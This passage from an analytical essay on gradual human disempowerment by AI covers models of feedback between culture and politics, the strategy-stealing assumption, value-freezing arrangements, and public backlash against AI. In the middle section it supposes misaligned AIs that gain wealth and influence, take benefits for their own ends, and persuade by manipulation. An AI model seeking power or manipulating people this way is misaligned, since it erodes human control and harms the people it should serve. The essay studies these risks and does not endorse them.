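Kulveit and colleagues warn that a loss in one system can spread to the others, since nothing in the links between them favours human values. Whether the loss grows or shrinks as it spreads depends on how each system responds. *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions* (Bisin and Verdier, 2024) models this precisely for human societies, treating culture as the mix of values within a group and institutions as the weight each group carries in political decisions.

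Culture and institutions are complements if a change in one produces a change in the other that reinforces the first. In one example, the ruling class consists of aristocrats, who value leisure and live off taxes, and a bourgeoisie that shares the workers' values. If the bourgeoisie dominates, it gives workers some control over taxes. Aristocrats then have less reason to pass on their way of life, so the bourgeoisie grows and shares more power.

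Culture and institutions are substitutes when a change in one prompts a change in the other that works against the first. In another example, citizens vary in public spirit and officials are tempted by corruption. When public spirit is widespread, there is less need to give citizens formal power over officials. Conversely, a fall in public spirit should create a reason to strengthen citizens' power, which helps public spirit recover.

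As a simplified example, suppose that AI reduces people's cultural influence by 10 points on some scale, and that this loss reduces their political influence, which in turn reduces their cultural influence further.

| How culture and politics respond to each other | Final cultural loss | Final political loss |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 10 | 0 |
| Each point lost in one costs half a point in the other | 13.3 | 6.7 |
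| Each point lost in one costs 0.9 points in the other | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| Cultural loss prompts people to gain half as much political influence, and each point gained restores half a point of culture | 8 | A gain of 4 |

When the two systems reinforce each other, the total cultural loss is 10/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the product of the two effects. In the second row, *k* is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. As *k* approaches 1, the total loss grows without limit. When *k* is 1 or more, the loss continues until something outside the model stops it. Bisin and Verdier derive the same condition for whether a society settles near its starting point.

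This partly reconciles Krueger and Davidson. If culture and politics are complements, a society in good shape will tend to improve, as Davidson expected, and one that suffers a large enough setback will get worse in every respect, as Krueger fears. We can't tell from the strength of the links which direction the initial change will take. Quebec looks more like a case of substitutes, since French speakers' economic weakness helped hold together a majority that later used its votes to regain economic ground.

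In Bisin and Verdier's basic model, those in power choose the next period's institutions as if those institutions would never change again. For example, a parliament might let AI systems draft its budgets because the drafts are better. The next parliament, which has grown used to AI's judgement, might let them set the budget within limits, and a later one might remove the limits. Each step could look sensible to the people who took it, though the first parliament would have rejected the last step. In the model, change slows down and may stop early if people look even one step further ahead. Rulers in the past often seem not to have looked that far ahead. Bisin and Verdier cite the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who found that in most of the transitions to democracy in his sample, rulers had miscalculated, often by starting a limited reform that they couldn't stop.

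The model doesn't include AI, so we can't use it to learn whether the links between AI-made culture and politics are complements, or how strong they are. But it does show what to measure, which is whether the public tightens or loosens its hold on institutions in response to a cultural loss.

### Matching the other side's strategies

The example in which believers give away their wealth assumed that all wealth grows at the same rate. This is close to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. Under that assumption, for any strategy that an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources and well-aligned AI could use a similar one. If so, people who keep their values should also keep their share of the world's wealth, whatever their neighbours come to believe.

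People's share of wealth can fall below the 80% floor even if only the original 20% give. If AIs' wealth grows 3% a year faster than people's, people's share falls to about 75% after 30 years and 53% after 60.

Davidson suggests reasons why people who keep their values might fall behind. Those who dislike what is happening will tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies. Some will join in anyway, and may then change their beliefs to feel good about what they do. If the only competitive AIs are poorly aligned, careful investors will have to use them too, and those AIs may take most of the benefit for their own ends. Similarly, people who refuse to manipulate others can't copy a persuasion strategy that consists of manipulation.

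A reply on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even with an AI to advise them. Davidson answered that such rules favour the humans who are allowed to invest, not AIs. That seems right, but it means strategy-stealing could protect a few rich people while everyone else's share of wealth and power shrank.

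People could also use AI to hold on to the values they have now. An owner might tell an AI trustee to keep the family's money for human descendants and to ignore any later change of mind. Davidson sketches a law under which the state would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. His aim was to keep people from depending on yearly payments from the state. The law would also stop them from giving their capital away, which would block the route in the first table until voters repealed the law.

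Such arrangements could last a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values and carry them out for millions of years. Earlier attempts were weaker. For example, English landowners used legal settlements to stop their heirs from selling the family estate, but Parliament gave the heirs a power of sale in 1882.

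Freezing values would protect bad ones as much as good ones. A slave-owning family that froze its values in 1750 would have bound its descendants to defend slavery. Freezing values would also rule out a possibility Kulveit wants to leave open, that a wiser humanity might one day decide, after long reflection, to hand over some things to AI. A milder safeguard would be to delay irreversible gifts and votes, for example by requiring a second decision ten years later, so that people could still change their minds.

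### Backlash

All these routes assume that few people fight back. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is the main weakness of gradual scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Since then, opponents of AI have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data.

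Jedlička also relies on reactance, the psychological finding that people try to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away. He expects some people to grow attached to AI and others to rebel against it, and these groups could harden into political blocs of "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". The expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and the upheaval could redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity". He does not predict who would win, and notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects the outcome to vary between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions are so different.

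Polls support his view of the public mood. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The lopsided vote in Oklahoma suggests that lawmakers see little risk in opposing AI rights. A majority vote to give AIs property therefore looks unlikely in the near future.

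The polls are less reassuring about slower routes, because someone can worry about AI in general and still trust the one they talk to every night. Reactance also needs a visible threat, so influence that nobody notices would provoke no reaction, and neither would a billionaire's decision to leave a fortune to a company that AIs run. Reactance can even lead people to defend an AI, as it did in August 2025, when users protested because they felt that OpenAI was taking away something they valued.

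Resistance also works best while people have something to withhold. The Hollywood strike succeeded because studios still needed writers, and lawmakers still need votes. If culture changes before the economy and politics do, people who oppose the change can use their wages, savings and votes to fight it. Workers who had already lost their jobs to AI would find that harder. The advantage lasts only while enough people want to resist, and a generation that grew up with AI companions may support the change.
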